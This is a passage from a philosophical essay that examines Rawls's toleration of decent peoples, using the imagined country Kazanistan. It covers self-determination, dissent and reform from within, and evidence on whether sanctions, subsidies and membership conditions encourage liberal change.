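Katzer argues that self-determination best explains why Rawls keeps his list of human rights short, and so why he can count decent peoples as decent. Katzer's argument rests partly on rejecting other explanations. Rawls says that his list is not "politically parochial", but we cannot tell whether a longer list would be parochial until we weigh the reasons for it. He also says that social cooperation is impossible without the listed rights, but this does not show that no other rights belong on the list. Some readers think that he kept the list short because violations justify forceful intervention. Katzer replies that Rawls says only that honouring human rights rules out such intervention, and that Rawls asks liberal peoples to do more than refrain from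 force.

On Katzer's reading of the argument, a liberal people wants justice for all peoples as well as for its own citizens, but it also cares that people elsewhere value their own political practices, even where these do not treat everyone equally. If that attachment is strong and widespread, letting a people continue in its own way may matter more than spreading liberal institutions. But self-determination has this weight only because it protects a good in the lives of a people's members, so a regime that does not protect their good cannot appeal to it. Katzer takes the criteria of decency, including respect for human rights, to show whether a society is protecting its members' good.

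An advantage of this reading is that a liberal can accept it without accepting the rest of Rawls's theory. Katzer quotes the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who similarly thinks that the value of political self-determination is itself a reason to resist the idea that every society must guarantee equal basic liberties.

### Whether unequal members decide together

In a decent people, some members make the decisions and the others are only consulted. If a ship's captain asks the passengers where they would like to go, listens, and then chooses the port himself, it would be odd to say that the passengers determined the course. Tan's complaint, which Wu quotes, is that tolerating decent peoples "lets down dissenting individual members" of them. Self-determination seems a poor answer to this complaint if the dissenters have no part in the decisions.

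Rawls thinks that a people's members must have some say, which is why he leaves out benevolent absolutisms. He also seems to see that responsibility depends on free choice. In a second example about wealth, one people grows poorer relative to another because its women, following their religious and social values, have more children. Rawls assumes in a footnote that these choices are voluntary, because the women have the basic elements of equal justice, including liberty of conscience. Suppose that Kazanistan's rulers choose the pastoral life after consulting every group. A young Christian who wanted a factory job will be poorer because of a decision that only Muslims had the power to make. A losing voter in a democracy also has to live with a decision she opposed, but her vote counted as much as anyone else's.

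The philosopher David Reidy, whom Shang (2021) quotes at length in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, replies that a decent political system belongs to its members because they use their own moral and political judgement to shape it, and that outsiders who force it to change fail to respect that judgement. At the end of the nineteenth century, women could not vote in national elections in England or in most of the United States. If equal political rights were necessary for self-determination, Reidy argues, neither country would have had a right against other countries forcing it to give women the vote. Many liberals would hesitate to accept that conclusion.

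The example of Victorian England is good evidence that a people can have a claim against coercion even if its members lack equal political rights, but it is weaker evidence that such a people is owed recognition. For Rawls, even a benevolent absolutism that honours human rights has a claim against coercion, so having that claim does not show that a people governs itself. One could hold both that no foreign power should have imposed sanctions on Victorian England and that English men, not the English people, chose its governments.

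Shang tries to show how an unequal system could become the choice of the whole people. If rulers give different voices an adequate hearing, then over time the basic political arrangement may count as a collective choice, even if it keeps nonliberal institutions. The argument therefore depends on the freedom to dissent. But Shang objects that Rawls's list of human rights leaves out the Universal Declaration's articles on freedom of opinion and expression, and on peaceful assembly and association.

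This objection can be partly answered, since a decent people must have a system of consultation as well as honour human rights, and its officials may not simply ignore dissenters. But Rawls says that people often express dissent when their group selects its representatives, and that dissent must stay within the "basic framework" of the society's idea of the common good. A Christian who asks for more Christian schools is clearly within that framework, but one who says that the state should have no official religion may be challenging the framework itself, and Rawls does not make clear whether she is free to do so. If people find it hard to oppose an arrangement, their acceptance of it is weaker evidence that they chose it.

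One might also reply that if Kazanistan's Christians are loyal to its institutions, they might share in its decisions as a contented member of a family shares in plans that someone else made. But Wei reports Eric Cavallero's argument that decent societies are unlikely to win the loyalty of most of their members. Wei answers that in ideal theory the members of well-ordered societies are loyal by definition, but this leaves open whether a society with unequal citizenship could meet that definition. Loyalty is also different from having a say, since people can love a country they do not help to govern. The good that Rawls describes includes both attachment to a culture and taking part in its public life. The lawyer may be fully attached to her culture, but her government limits her part in its public life, so the good that Rawls appeals to also gives her grounds for complaint against her own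 government.

Rawls can still argue that outsiders would do worse. If liberal governments wrote a constitution for Kazanistan, neither the judge nor the lawyer would have decided on it, and those governments would not have to answer to either. This is a good argument against imposing a constitution, but a weaker one against pressure for a single change, such as giving everybody an equal vote, because more of Kazanistan's people would then take part in its later decisions.

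### How much self-determination weighs

Katzer raises a further problem about what self-determination rules out. People usually understand it as freedom from coercive interference, and many would agree that a decently governed people should have this. Rawls needs a more controversial version, because he thinks liberal governments should not even offer a decent people subsidies for becoming more liberal. Yet a government that turns down a subsidy has still decided for itself. Katzer points out that defenders of Rawls sometimes miss the difference between coercion and such offers, as when Stephen Macedo argues that citizens of decently run countries do not want to lose their political independence. Hardly anyone disagrees, but a country can keep its independence while other governments criticise it.

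Existing human rights treaties show that governments have options between coercion and silence. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains many of the rights that Rawls leaves off his list of human rights, and governments that support it openly say that every state should respect them. They may criticise states that do not, or consider human rights when they distribute aid, but they generally do not use force against a state for restricting free speech or discriminating by religion. Katzer thinks that a state under this kind of pressure can usually continue its policies, and that a longer list of human rights would therefore threaten self-determination less than Rawls suggests. This argument is more convincing for criticism than for aid, because a poor country that depends on foreign money for its hospitals may not feel free to continue its policies.

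Where pressure is mild, Rawls could appeal again to self-respect. A United Nations resolution against Kazanistan's religious test would leave its government in control, but its people might still feel that other peoples looked down on them. This helps Rawls only if a decent people deserves not to be told that its institutions fall short, and he himself allows liberal peoples to raise critical objections to decent societies. He would have to show that a collective, official demand for equal citizenship is disrespectful in a way that a single liberal people's objection is not. It may be, because an official standard makes a government that fails to meet it look like an offender, while one equal can object to another. But the difference seems small compared with the lawyer's interest in equal citizenship.

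Katzer concludes that a liberal may reasonably give self-determination as much weight as Rawls does, but that Rawls has not shown that supporting a more demanding list of human rights is unreasonable. This seems right, because self-determination gives liberals a strong reason not to force a decent people to change, but it is a weaker objection to a liberal who only wants to make equal citizenship an international standard.

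## Reform from within

Rawls hopes that respect will lead a decent people to liberalise by itself. He therefore does not think he is asking Kazanistan's Christians to wait for ever for equal citizenship, though a liberal who wants it to become an international standard may think he is. The passage in which he expresses this hope combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

### Four claims about change

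Rawls observes that all societies change gradually, so liberals should not assume that a decent society cannot reform itself. He argues that members' dissent can, over the years, alter the society's idea of the common good. He adds that liberal peoples encourage this process when they recognise a decent people as a full member of the Society of Peoples, and that withholding respect "might well" stifle it. He also appeals to liberals' confidence in their own institutions. If constitutional democracy is the better form of society, as he believes, liberals can suppose that a decent people shown due respect may be more likely to see democracy's advantages in time.

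The observation about gradual change is hard to dispute, but the change could go in either direction. A devout Muslim in Kazanistan may object that the government is too generous to Christian schools, and officials owe him as serious a reply as they owe the Christian lawyer who wants to be a judge. If enough people came to agree with him, Kazanistan could become less liberal through the procedure Rawls describes.

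Decent societies are supposed to become more liberal because liberal institutions are better, but people do not always adopt an arrangement they recognize as better, especially if they would lose by it. Kazanistan's ministers might conclude that their country would be fairer if Christians could hold high office, and still prefer not to compete with them for ministerial posts. Liberals who are confident in their convictions have reason to think they can offer good arguments, but much less reason to predict that those arguments will lead to reform.

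The claim about recognition is the most ambitious of the four, because it compares two policies. It could be false even if decent societies reform themselves through dissent, since they might reform sooner under pressure. Rawls offers no historical evidence for it in this passage.

### What the hope adds to the argument

If liberal governments recognised Kazanistan only because they expected it to liberalise, their recognition would be a tactic. Most of what Rawls writes counts against such a strategy. A people qualifies for membership by its present conduct and institutions, and he does not require it to reform. He says the aim of the Law of Peoples would be fully achieved when every society had a liberal or decent regime, so it could be achieved even if Kazanistan always reserved its high courts for Muslims. He even remarks that something like Kazanistan is the best we can realistically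 hope for.

In one sentence, Rawls names two things that the Law of Peoples treats as "overriding the lack of liberal justice in decent societies": the wider structure of relations among peoples, and the "merits of its political climate in encouraging reforms in a liberal direction". That sentence is harder to reconcile with the view that reform is merely a welcome side effect, because it makes the encouragement of reform part of what outweighs the injustice.

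Read strictly, the sentence implies that the injustice is outweighed only when reform is in prospect. A decent people that had firmly decided against reform would then lose its claim to toleration, even though it still met every criterion of decency. Rawls never says this, and the word "climate" suggests a better reading, on which he is describing a merit of the Society of Peoples as a whole. A general practice can be worth keeping for what it tends to achieve, even if it fails in a particular case. A free press is valuable partly because it exposes corruption, but that is no reason to close newspapers that have never exposed any. Similarly, recognition might be the right general policy because it tends to encourage reform, and Kazanistan could keep its standing even if it never reformed.

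This reading protects each decent people, but the policy still depends partly on whether recognition encourages reform. If recognition generally delayed reform, mutual respect among peoples would have to outweigh the injustice by itself. Rawls calls mutual respect the most important of his reasons, so he presumably thinks it could.

The hope of reform also affects how heavy a burden toleration imposes. A liberal may accept that Kazanistan deserves respect and still hesitate, because the burden falls on people like the lawyer, who never agreed to bear it. It matters a good deal whether her exclusion will last ten years or whether her granddaughter will face it too. If Kazanistan never changes, the burden will be heavier than Rawls hoped, although Kazanistan will still have whatever earned it respect.

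Margaret Jenkins (2005) defends Rawls in *Being Liberal Abroad* and finds "a theory of political change" underlying his book. Even if a world of liberal democracies would be best, liberals still have to ask how they may rightly bring it about when many people do not share that vision. On this account, toleration restricts the means liberals may use, and the restriction still holds when the permitted means fail. Similarly, a surgeon who needs a patient's consent does not gain the right to operate because the patient keeps refusing. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the patient refuses on her own behalf, while Kazanistan's rulers also refuse on behalf of its Christians.

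Jenkins also thinks Rawls moderates the goal itself, so that decent peoples can accept the international order's aims from their own point of view. This would explain why Rawls's official aim stops at decency while he personally hopes for more. Liberal peoples can hope for a liberal world and argue for it without making that hope part of the rules that decent peoples are also supposed to accept.

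### Dissent that has to pass through the hierarchy

If reform comes from dissent, it matters who can dissent and how, and Rawls allows more than the word "consultation" suggests. Officials may not dismiss objectors as incompetent, and a government that did so would be what he calls a "paternalistic regime". Objectors who are not satisfied with the reply may protest again if they explain why, and officials then owe them a fuller answer. In the Kazanistan he imagines, dissent has already led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, because the judiciary agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of the common good.

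Tan doubts that dissent of this kind is adequate. He imagines a decent society in which women who want to question their subordinate political position may do so only through representatives such as male heads of household, religious leaders or tribal leaders. In a footnote he suggests that women in Saudi Arabia may be in this situation. These women have to object to the hierarchy through people who hold authority in it. The values that restrict how they may speak are the ones they object to, and a husband who believes that wives should obey is unlikely to present his wife's objection well.

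The book contains material for a reply. One of Rawls's guidelines for Kazanistan is that the body representing a group must include some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests. He also discusses women directly, suggesting that where people have long suffered oppression that violated their human rights, a majority of their representatives might come from among them. A society that let women speak only through men would ignore this suggestion, and if women counted as a group, it would also break the guideline.

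But the guidelines do not require that women count as a group. A woman might belong to a weavers' association whose representatives are all weavers and all men. The association meets the guideline, yet she is still in the position Tan described. The suggestion about majorities may not help her either, since Rawls makes it for victims of human rights violations, and his list of human rights does not include an equal share in political power. He could fix this by requiring that any class of people the constitution ranks lower have its own representatives. That would fit the purpose of his consultation hierarchy, though it would only give the women a voice in decisions that others still made.

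Tan calls it paradoxical to say that his imagined society provides adequately for dissent. Even so, people can sometimes win equality through institutions that exclude them. In 1918 an all-male Parliament gave the vote to British women over thirty who met a property qualification. The women who campaigned for it had no votes to offer in return, but they could publish newspapers, circulate petitions, hold public meetings and march. Rawls's list of human rights leaves out freedom of expression and assembly, as Shang complains, so a decent people might allow its women a formal hearing and little else. Rawls observes in a footnote that rulers in Islamic political history often consulted people to obtain a commitment of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was. A hearing held for those purposes would do little for reform.

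The imagined reform in Kazanistan also shows when dissent is most likely to succeed. The judges changed the norms about women because those norms conflicted with a principle the judges already accepted. Jenkins thinks this is the general pattern, with dissenters arguing from the principles and texts of their society's own doctrine. She compares them to the Muslim Women's League, an American organisation that argues for women's freedom and equality from within Islam.

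The Christian lawyer could try something similar. Rawls attributes to Kazanistan's rulers the doctrine that God wills the differences between religions and that communities of different beliefs are to respect one another. She could ask them how a ban on Christian judges shows respect. It is a fair argument, but she would be interpreting a religion that is not hers, before judges who all belong to it. If she objected to having an official religion at all, Jenkins thinks emigration would be her only option. Emigration might be good for the lawyer, but it would do little for reform, because the people who leave are the ones who would have pressed for it.

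Tan points out that a hierarchical society in which nobody openly dissents may be a successful tyranny that has indoctrinated its members. Liberals who want to know whether Kazanistan is decent should therefore look for people who complain in public, and then check what happened to them.

### What sanctions do to political freedom

Political scientists have tested a claim close to Rawls's own about pressure and reform. Western governments often impose sanctions with the declared aim of promoting democracy or human rights, and studies conflict on whether political freedom in the target countries then improves.

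*Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights* covers sanctions by the United Nations, the United States and the European Union from 1990 to 2021. Countries that attract such sanctions are usually in trouble already, so a simple comparison with other countries would attribute damage done by a coup, for example, to the sanctions. To reduce this problem, the study compares each newly sanctioned country with countries that had the same sanctions record over the previous four years but were not sanctioned that year. It gives most weight to countries that resembled the sanctioned one in coups and disputed elections, pro-democracy protest, voting alongside the United States and EU members in the UN General Assembly, and growing civil conflict. It found suitable comparisons for 60 of the 86 times these sanctions began.

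On a scale of electoral democracy from 0 to 1, the sanctioned countries fell about 0.06 behind the comparison countries in the year the sanctions began, and about 0.08 behind in the following year. For comparison, Hungary's score dropped by about 0.05 between 2009 and 2010, the year Viktor Orbán returned to power. Protection from torture, arbitrary imprisonment and execution also declined, but this result is less reliable because the sanctioned countries were already following a somewhat different trend before the sanctions.

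Since about 2005, Western governments have relied less on broad embargoes and more on measures aimed at leaders and particular industries, such as asset freezes and travel bans. Results since then have been no better and may have been worse. Even after weighting, the sanctioned countries had slightly more coups and disputed elections than the others, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm, though the author doubts that a closer match would make the harm disappear.

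Older research had similar results. In *Coercive or corrosive*, Peksen and Drury (2010) studied the years from 1972 to 2000 and found that economic sanctions significantly reduced democratic freedoms, both immediately and over the longer term. They argue that a government can use the economic hardship to strengthen its hold on power and weaken the opposition, and that it has a new incentive to restrict political liberties when it sees the sanctions as a threat to its authority.

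Von Soest and Wahman, in E-International Relations' *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, are more hopeful. They criticize earlier researchers for not clearly separating sanctions meant to promote democracy from those with other goals. In their data on EU, UN and US sanctions against authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2010, sanctions aimed at democracy were associated with higher levels of democracy on average, though some were counterproductive. Leaders under these sanctions were more likely to lose power, and their countries more often changed their basic political institutions, for example by allowing several parties to compete. Pospieszna and Weber (2020), in *Amplifying and nullifying the impact of democratic sanctions*, used data for 1989 to 2015 and also report a generally positive effect, which was weaker where donors sent aid through the target country's public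 sector.

*Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions* also separates sanctions by their aim, so that distinction does not explain the disagreement. It finds harm from sanctions over democracy and human rights, and no strong effect from those over other matters. Differences in period, measures and methods of comparison probably explain some of the disagreement. The newer study deserves more weight because it covers more years and constructs its comparison group explicitly. But it follows each country for only about three years after sanctions begin, so a regime that cracked down for three years and then collapsed would count only as a failure.

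The type of demand may also matter. In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, Djankov and Su (2024) examined sanctions over the past thirty years and found them effective only when the goal was easy to measure, such as ending a war, in contrast to sanctions over human rights violations and democratic stability. A demand that Kazanistan appoint judges without regard to religion would be easier to check than a general demand for democracy, so this finding is only partly discouraging for Rawls's critics.

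Because Rawls relies on dissent, the effect of foreign pressure on dissent matters most for his argument. In a study of Iran, Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) report mixed results from earlier research. Some researchers found that comprehensive sanctions increased support for the Iranian government, and that autocratic regimes that control the media can use sanctions to mobilise their people. Others found that threats of sanctions set off protests against governments, and linked sanctions to more dissent, both violent and peaceful. Even if foreign pressure encourages dissent, political freedom may fall and dissenters may end up worse off, because a government that faces more protest may also repress it more harshly.

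### How much of this applies to Kazanistan

Most of the governments in these studies fall well short of decency. For example, the European Union and the United States imposed sanctions on Burundi in 2015 after its president grabbed power and protesters were attacked. Rawls would class many such governments as outlaw states, since they violate even his short list of human rights. The figures in *Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions* are estimates for the kind of country that governments actually sanction, which is unlike Kazanistan.

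Tan thinks that no real country qualifies as a decent people, but in 2005 he named the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia as close examples. The political science website Good Authority lists Saudi Arabia among the American allies that have escaped sanctions over democracy. There may therefore be very little evidence about how such sanctions affect the countries that most resemble Kazanistan.

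It is hard to tell whether the evidence overstates or understates the harm that pressure would do in Kazanistan. Sanctions seem to backfire largely because rulers who fear losing power turn on their opponents. A decent government could not jail its critics and remain decent, and it would lose less by admitting Christians to the high courts than a dictator would lose by holding a free election. Pressure might therefore do less harm in Kazanistan than it did in Burundi. But Kazanistan's people have better reasons to be loyal to their government, so foreign threats might unite them more firmly behind it. Christians who asked for reform while foreigners were punishing the country could easily look like accomplices.

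Even clear proof that sanctions fail would not establish that recognition succeeds. The unsanctioned countries in these studies include some that other governments criticised, ignored or merely traded with, and nobody sorted them by whether liberal governments respected them. The studies are therefore relevant to whether liberal peoples should refrain from punishing a decent people, but not directly to whether they should give it equal standing, which the cosmopolitans Tan describes would withhold partly as an incentive to become liberal.

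### Criticism and the offer of membership

Rawls accepts exclusion as a way to press outlaw states to change. Well-ordered peoples may expose an oppressive regime's cruelty in a public forum. Because criticism alone is unlikely to work, they may also refuse to admit the regime to mutually beneficial arrangements. Rawls could be accused of inconsistency for expecting exclusion to improve outlaw states but to discourage decent peoples from reforming.

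Rawls does suggest one relevant difference. He thinks even outlaw regimes are not wholly indifferent to criticism, especially when it rests on principles they cannot easily dismiss as liberal or Western. A government that keeps slaves could not plausibly reply that opposition to slavery is a Western custom. But if Kazanistan's government told its critics that equal citizenship is a liberal idea, Rawls would agree.

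Yet foreign criticism about equality can help people who are already fighting for it. In December 1952 the American Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination, which Soviet propaganda exploited, was harming the country's foreign relations. In 1954 the Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The Black Americans who brought the case could appeal to their own constitution's promise of equal protection, much as the women of Kazanistan appealed to their society's idea of the common good. Other countries had criticised the United States while still treating it as an equal. One case cannot show how much the criticism contributed, but this one fits a policy that Rawls permits, in which liberal peoples recognise a society and keep objecting to its injustices.

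The European Union has come closer to trying what Rawls's critics propose. Since 1993 it has required candidates for membership to have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first group of formerly communist countries to begin negotiations, because of the conduct of Vladimír Mečiar's government. Opposition parties formed a new government after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. Turkey abolished the death penalty and passed other reforms while its prospects of membership looked good. As those prospects faded, its government put growing pressure on the courts and the press. Both countries also had domestic reasons for these changes, and countries that apply to join the Union are more willing than most to be changed by it.

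These cases support conditional benefits better than they support withholding recognition. Norway and Switzerland do not belong to the European Union, and nobody regards them as less than equal to its members. The Union offered Slovakia large benefits on certain conditions and recognised it as an equal state throughout. If liberal peoples denied Kazanistan good standing in the Society of Peoples, they would withhold the equal status that Slovakia already had. Kazanistan's rulers might reform, as candidates for the Union have, or they might resent the demand and stop listening.

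An offer of membership also loses its force once a country has joined. Hungary met the Union's conditions and entered in 2004, but its democratic institutions weakened after 2010. Rawls would admit Kazanistan at the start, so liberal peoples could never use the offer of membership as leverage. They would have to rely on argument and the example of their own societies, and reform might not come within the lawyer's lifetime.

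## The refusal to use sanctions or subsidies

Rawls says that liberal governments may object to Kazanistan's religious test for judges but may not impose sanctions over it. He also advises them not to pay a decent people to become more liberal. This advice is harder to defend, since an offer of money threatens nobody.

### The word "therefore"

Rawls considers an opponent who thinks liberals need no principle for tolerating non-liberal societies. The opponent says that liberals disagree about which liberal conception of justice is the most reasonable, but agree that non-liberal societies fail to treat people as truly free and equal, although those people have all the necessary powers of reason and moral feeling. The opponent concludes that non-liberal societies are always properly subject to some political, economic or military sanction, depending on the case, and that liberal governments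 should gradually push them in a liberal direction until every society is liberal.

Rawls italicises "therefore" because he thinks the opponent has skipped a step. The opponent moves from how a government treats its own members to what other governments may do to it. That move needs the further premise that any society which fails to treat its members as free and equal is, other things being equal, a proper object of sanctions. Few people would accept a similar premise about families. A father who favours his son over his daughter wrongs her, but his neighbours are not entitled to fine him for it.

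Rawls says in this passage that liberals cannot know whether the missing premise is true until they have worked out a reasonable Law of Peoples, because one purpose of that law is to settle which societies are open to sanctions. He makes the same complaint about philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who would begin with a single original position for all the individuals in the world. In his view, they assume without argument that only a liberal democratic society can be acceptable. Tan accuses him of assuming the opposite, but even if Tan is right, the opponent's argument still lacks a premise.

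An opponent could supply the missing premise by saying that outsiders may act whenever a government seriously wrongs its members and they can stop it without unreasonable harm or expense. Most liberals accept something like this for massacres, and the opponent could claim that barring people from high office because of their religion is serious enough for milder measures. Rawls's point about "therefore" leaves room for an argument against sanctions but does not provide one, so he would still have to explain why this exclusion is not serious enough.

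Moreover, few of Rawls's critics are likely to reason as the opponent does. Someone can believe that every person has a right to equal liberty and that sanctions are the wrong response to most violations of it. Rawls tends to treat the belief about rights as if it entailed a particular foreign policy.

### Human rights as protection from sanctions

Rawls holds that honouring human rights protects a society from forceful intervention, and he counts sanctions as forceful. A liberal government that cut off diplomatic relations with Kazanistan over its judges would be intervening forcefully in his sense, even if it sent no soldiers.

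A footnote on outlaw states shows how the rule works. Rawls imagines a developed society like that of the Aztecs, which is harmless to its law-abiding neighbours but keeps its lower class as slaves and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He thinks other peoples should look for a tactful way to persuade its rulers that they cannot take part in international cooperation while these practices continue. If the offences are egregious and sanctions do not change the rulers' behaviour, he thinks armed intervention would be justified. Under Rawls's rule, Kazanistan's religious test for office does not justify any of these measures, because equal access to office is not on his list of human rights.

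Rawls thinks the rule also reflects the limits placed since the Second World War on a government's right to do as it likes at home. This explains the purpose of the list of human rights, but not why the list should be so short. A critic who wants equal citizenship on it could accept everything Rawls says about these limits.

Rawls keeps his list of human rights short, and so rejects sanctions against decent peoples, because he thinks decent institutions deserve respect. That reason would count even if sanctions carried no risk. Suppose a liberal government knew for certain that a tariff on Kazanistan's cotton would open the high courts to Christians within a month, and that no cotton picker would lose a day's work. Someone who opposed sanctions only because they tend to backfire would have no objection left, but Rawls would still object.

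Rawls also restricts the reasons that can justify intervention. He distinguishes a political case, which rests on the public reason of the Law of Peoples, from a moral or religious case, which rests on citizens' comprehensive doctrines. He thinks the political case must prevail if peace among very different societies is to be stable. So a Christian party in a liberal country could not justify the cotton tariff by saying that God wants Christians to serve as judges.

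But a liberal who favours the tariff would more likely say that Kazanistan denies some of its members equal citizenship. By Rawls's own standards, that is a political argument, and it fits neither of the two cases he distinguishes. He presumably thinks it also fails, because equal citizenship is not among the principles that liberal and decent peoples share. A liberal may still find it strange that this argument can justify striking down a law at home but not imposing a small tariff.

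### Paying for reform

Rawls's definition of toleration mentions sanctions but not rewards, so he discusses incentives separately. He calls their use a genuine question that raises many difficult issues, and offers only "a few orienting suggestions".

Rawls thinks that the United Nations, or an ideal version of it, should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because this would cause serious conflict among them. Kazanistan, for example, would be paying dues to an organisation that spent part of the money on persuading it to change its constitution.

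A decent people may, however, ask for money to liberalise. Rawls imagines a lending body similar to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. If Kazanistan wanted a loan to hold its first general election, he thinks the fund should treat the request like any other. It should not put Kazanistan ahead of a decent people that wanted to build a dam, because giving liberal reform priority might again set liberal and decent peoples against each other. In a footnote, Rawls notes that the actual IMF often attaches political conditions to its loans, including some that seem to require a move towards liberal democracy.

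Rawls also thinks it unreasonable for a liberal government's foreign policy to include subsidies that encourage other peoples to become more liberal, although private persons may raise funds for this. His main reasons are that a liberal government should attend first to its duty to assist burdened societies, and that self-determination is an important good for a people, so a liberal foreign policy should not even appear coercive.

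The point about burdened societies is sensible advice about priorities. A liberal government with a limited budget for foreign aid probably should help a country that cannot run a working legal system before it pays Kazanistan to improve one that works. But this is not an objection to subsidies from a government that can afford both.

Subsidies are harder to describe as coercive because, as Katzer's criticism brings out, Kazanistan could refuse the money. Rawls could reply that an incentive often becomes something like a sanction once a country depends on it. The European Union's GSP+ scheme, for example, cuts tariffs for poorer countries that ratify and carry out a list of international conventions, including several on human rights. In 2010 the Union withdrew these benefits from Sri Lanka because it was failing to carry out some of the human rights conventions. To Sri Lankan clothing firms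 that had built their business on the lower tariffs, losing them would have felt much like a penalty.

Yet Rawls accepts conditions on money elsewhere. He says that peoples who assist a burdened society may require it to respect the human rights of women, and that this does not improperly undermine its religion and culture, because all decent peoples recognise those rights. A burdened society needs the money far more than Kazanistan does, so it would find the offer much harder to refuse. If Rawls accepts the condition there, his objection to subsidies cannot rest on coercion alone and must also depend on what the donor asks for. On this view, liberal donors may ask for what all decent peoples owe their members, but not for what only liberal peoples owe theirs.

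The exception for private money is also hard to apply. The National Endowment for Democracy, founded in 1983, is legally a private American organisation, but Congress has provided most of its money. If it paid for a campaign to open Kazanistan's courts, Rawls should probably count the payment as a government subsidy, because otherwise any foreign ministry could get round his advice by setting up a foundation. He would have to accept the same campaign if a thousand private donors paid for it. Kazanistan's rulers might resent both campaigns equally, but only in the first would a people be using its government to try to change another people.

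### Pressure without invasion

Tan's cosmopolitan alternative allows liberal governments to do much of what Rawls advises against. Cosmopolitans would not invade a decent people, but they would deny it good standing, criticise it openly, negotiate, offer trade incentives and, "under appropriate conditions", use trade disincentives. They would also encourage liberal values through education, intellectual exchange and the spread of culture, which the political scientist Joseph Nye calls "soft power".

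Tan thinks liberals must give reasons for their criticism, avoid ill-informed attacks, answer replies in good faith and accept criticism of their own countries. His example of such criticism concerns the death penalty in the United States, which he thinks the United Nations should be free to discuss. In 1998 Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, dismissed a critical report commissioned by the United Nations as "dead on arrival". On Tan's terms, Kazanistan's ambassador could criticize American executions as well as defend his own country's courts.

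Critics of cosmopolitanism fear that liberals who call a regime illegitimate will soon want to overthrow it. The legal scholar Fernando Tesón has a reputation for reasoning this way. Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, counts his later work among the "hawkish" readings of Immanuel Kant used to justify armed intervention. Tan likewise says readers might take Tesón to believe that liberals must act on their judgements against non-liberal regimes. But Tan adds that Tesón wrote in 2003 that a regime's illegitimacy does not by itself justify intervention, and conceded that his earlier analysis had not made this explicit.

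In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law*, Tesón (1995) attacked Rawls's 1993 lecture for forgiving serious forms of oppression in the name of tolerance. Yet he agreed with Rawls that humanitarian intervention is permissible only in very serious cases. He considered hierarchical societies illegitimate, but not oppressive enough to justify abandoning "peaceful methods of diplomatic pressure to effect democratic reforms". Supporting war against tyrants is therefore consistent with opposing it against a decent society such as Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example.

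Tesón also suspects the motives of those who would represent hierarchical societies in an original position. He points out that nobody elected them, so they might favour a strong rule of non-intervention to stay in office. His suspicion also counts against Rawls's advice not to offer subsidies for reform, because the people with the most to gain from that advice are the ministers who would have to compete with Christians for their posts if Kazanistan liberalised.

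Rawls gave the 1993 lecture in a series for Amnesty International, which presses governments to release peaceful dissenters. Tesón also complains, less fairly, that the proposed Law of Peoples would put the organisation largely out of business. But Rawls allowed critical commentary on hierarchical societies even in 1993, and by 1999 he also allowed private fundraising for liberal reform. Amnesty could still write letters on a dissenter's behalf, but if his only complaint was that he had less freedom of speech than a liberal citizen, it could not claim that a decent government had broken a rule binding on all peoples.

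In *Political Liberalism Abroad*, Blake argues that liberal governments should promote liberal rights abroad, including democratic government, while remaining cautious about war. He proposes two lists of human rights. A short list, which international law could enforce, would govern military action. A fuller list would guide what governments do at their own discretion, through diplomacy, trade and negotiation. Rawls uses one short list for both purposes, so a people that meets the standard for avoiding invasion also meets the standard for avoiding a tariff. Blake's proposal shows that a liberal can separate the two standards. It is hard to see why a wrong should have to be as grave to justify a small tariff as to justify a war.

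Rawls's best reply is that decent peoples could accept the short list but not the fuller one. Blake admits this, but he thinks liberal states may sometimes act on principles that they know less liberal states could not accept, which Rawls wants to avoid.

### What each would allow

The table sets out what a liberal people could do about Kazanistan, or any other decent people, on each view.

| Measure | Rawls | Tan |
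|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Never, while the people remains decent | Almost never; it must meet the usual conditions for a just war |
| Economic or diplomatic sanctions | No | Trade disincentives under appropriate conditions; he does not discuss breaking off relations |
| Denial of equal standing in the Society of Peoples | No | Yes |
| Exclusion from the United Nations | No | No, at least for now, because all states need a place to talk |
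| Exclusion from trading blocs | Unclear | Yes, to encourage liberal reform |
| Subsidies or trade benefits in return for reform | Subsidies no; trade benefits not mentioned, but the same reasons apply | Yes |
| Loans for reform that the people requests | Yes, on the same terms as other loans | Not discussed |
| Condemnation by a body like the United Nations | Unclear | Yes, with reasons and a right of reply |
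| Criticism by a liberal government | Yes, but unclear how far it may go | Yes |
| Official cultural and educational exchange | Not discussed | Yes, including exchange meant to spread liberal values |
| Private criticism and fundraising | Yes | Criticism yes; fundraising not discussed |

It is unclear whether Rawls would let a liberal trading bloc exclude decent peoples such as Kazanistan. He describes organisations for fair trade and lending that should benefit all their members, and he recommends keeping out only outlaw regimes. A general trade organisation that shut out Kazanistan would conflict with this. But he also discusses liberal countries, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, voting to form a single federal union under a liberal conception of justice. Kazanistan could not join without becoming liberal, and it would have no complaint, since the members would be choosing how to govern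 themselves together. The European Union lies between a trade organisation and a federal state, so Rawls could probably accept its democratic conditions for membership if they protect its shared institutions, but not if their main purpose is to change its neighbours.

Two sentences in *The Law of Peoples* are harder to reconcile with this refusal. Rawls writes that an ideal United Nations might condemn "unjust domestic institutions in other countries" as well as clear violations of human rights, and might in grave cases try to correct them with economic sanctions. He also writes that a people cannot protest if world society condemns it for institutions that "limit the rights of minorities living among them". Kazanistan's institutions are unjust by liberal principles, and its constitution limits what Christians may do. Read literally, these sentences would let the United Nations condemn Kazanistan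 and perhaps impose sanctions on it.

Rawls almost certainly did not mean this. Both sentences come from the part of the book about liberal peoples, before he sets out the criteria of decency, and "rights" in the second sentence probably means human rights. He later says outright that a people that honours human rights may not be sanctioned. Still, a critic who wants the United Nations to speak up for Kazanistan's Christians can quote Rawls in her support.

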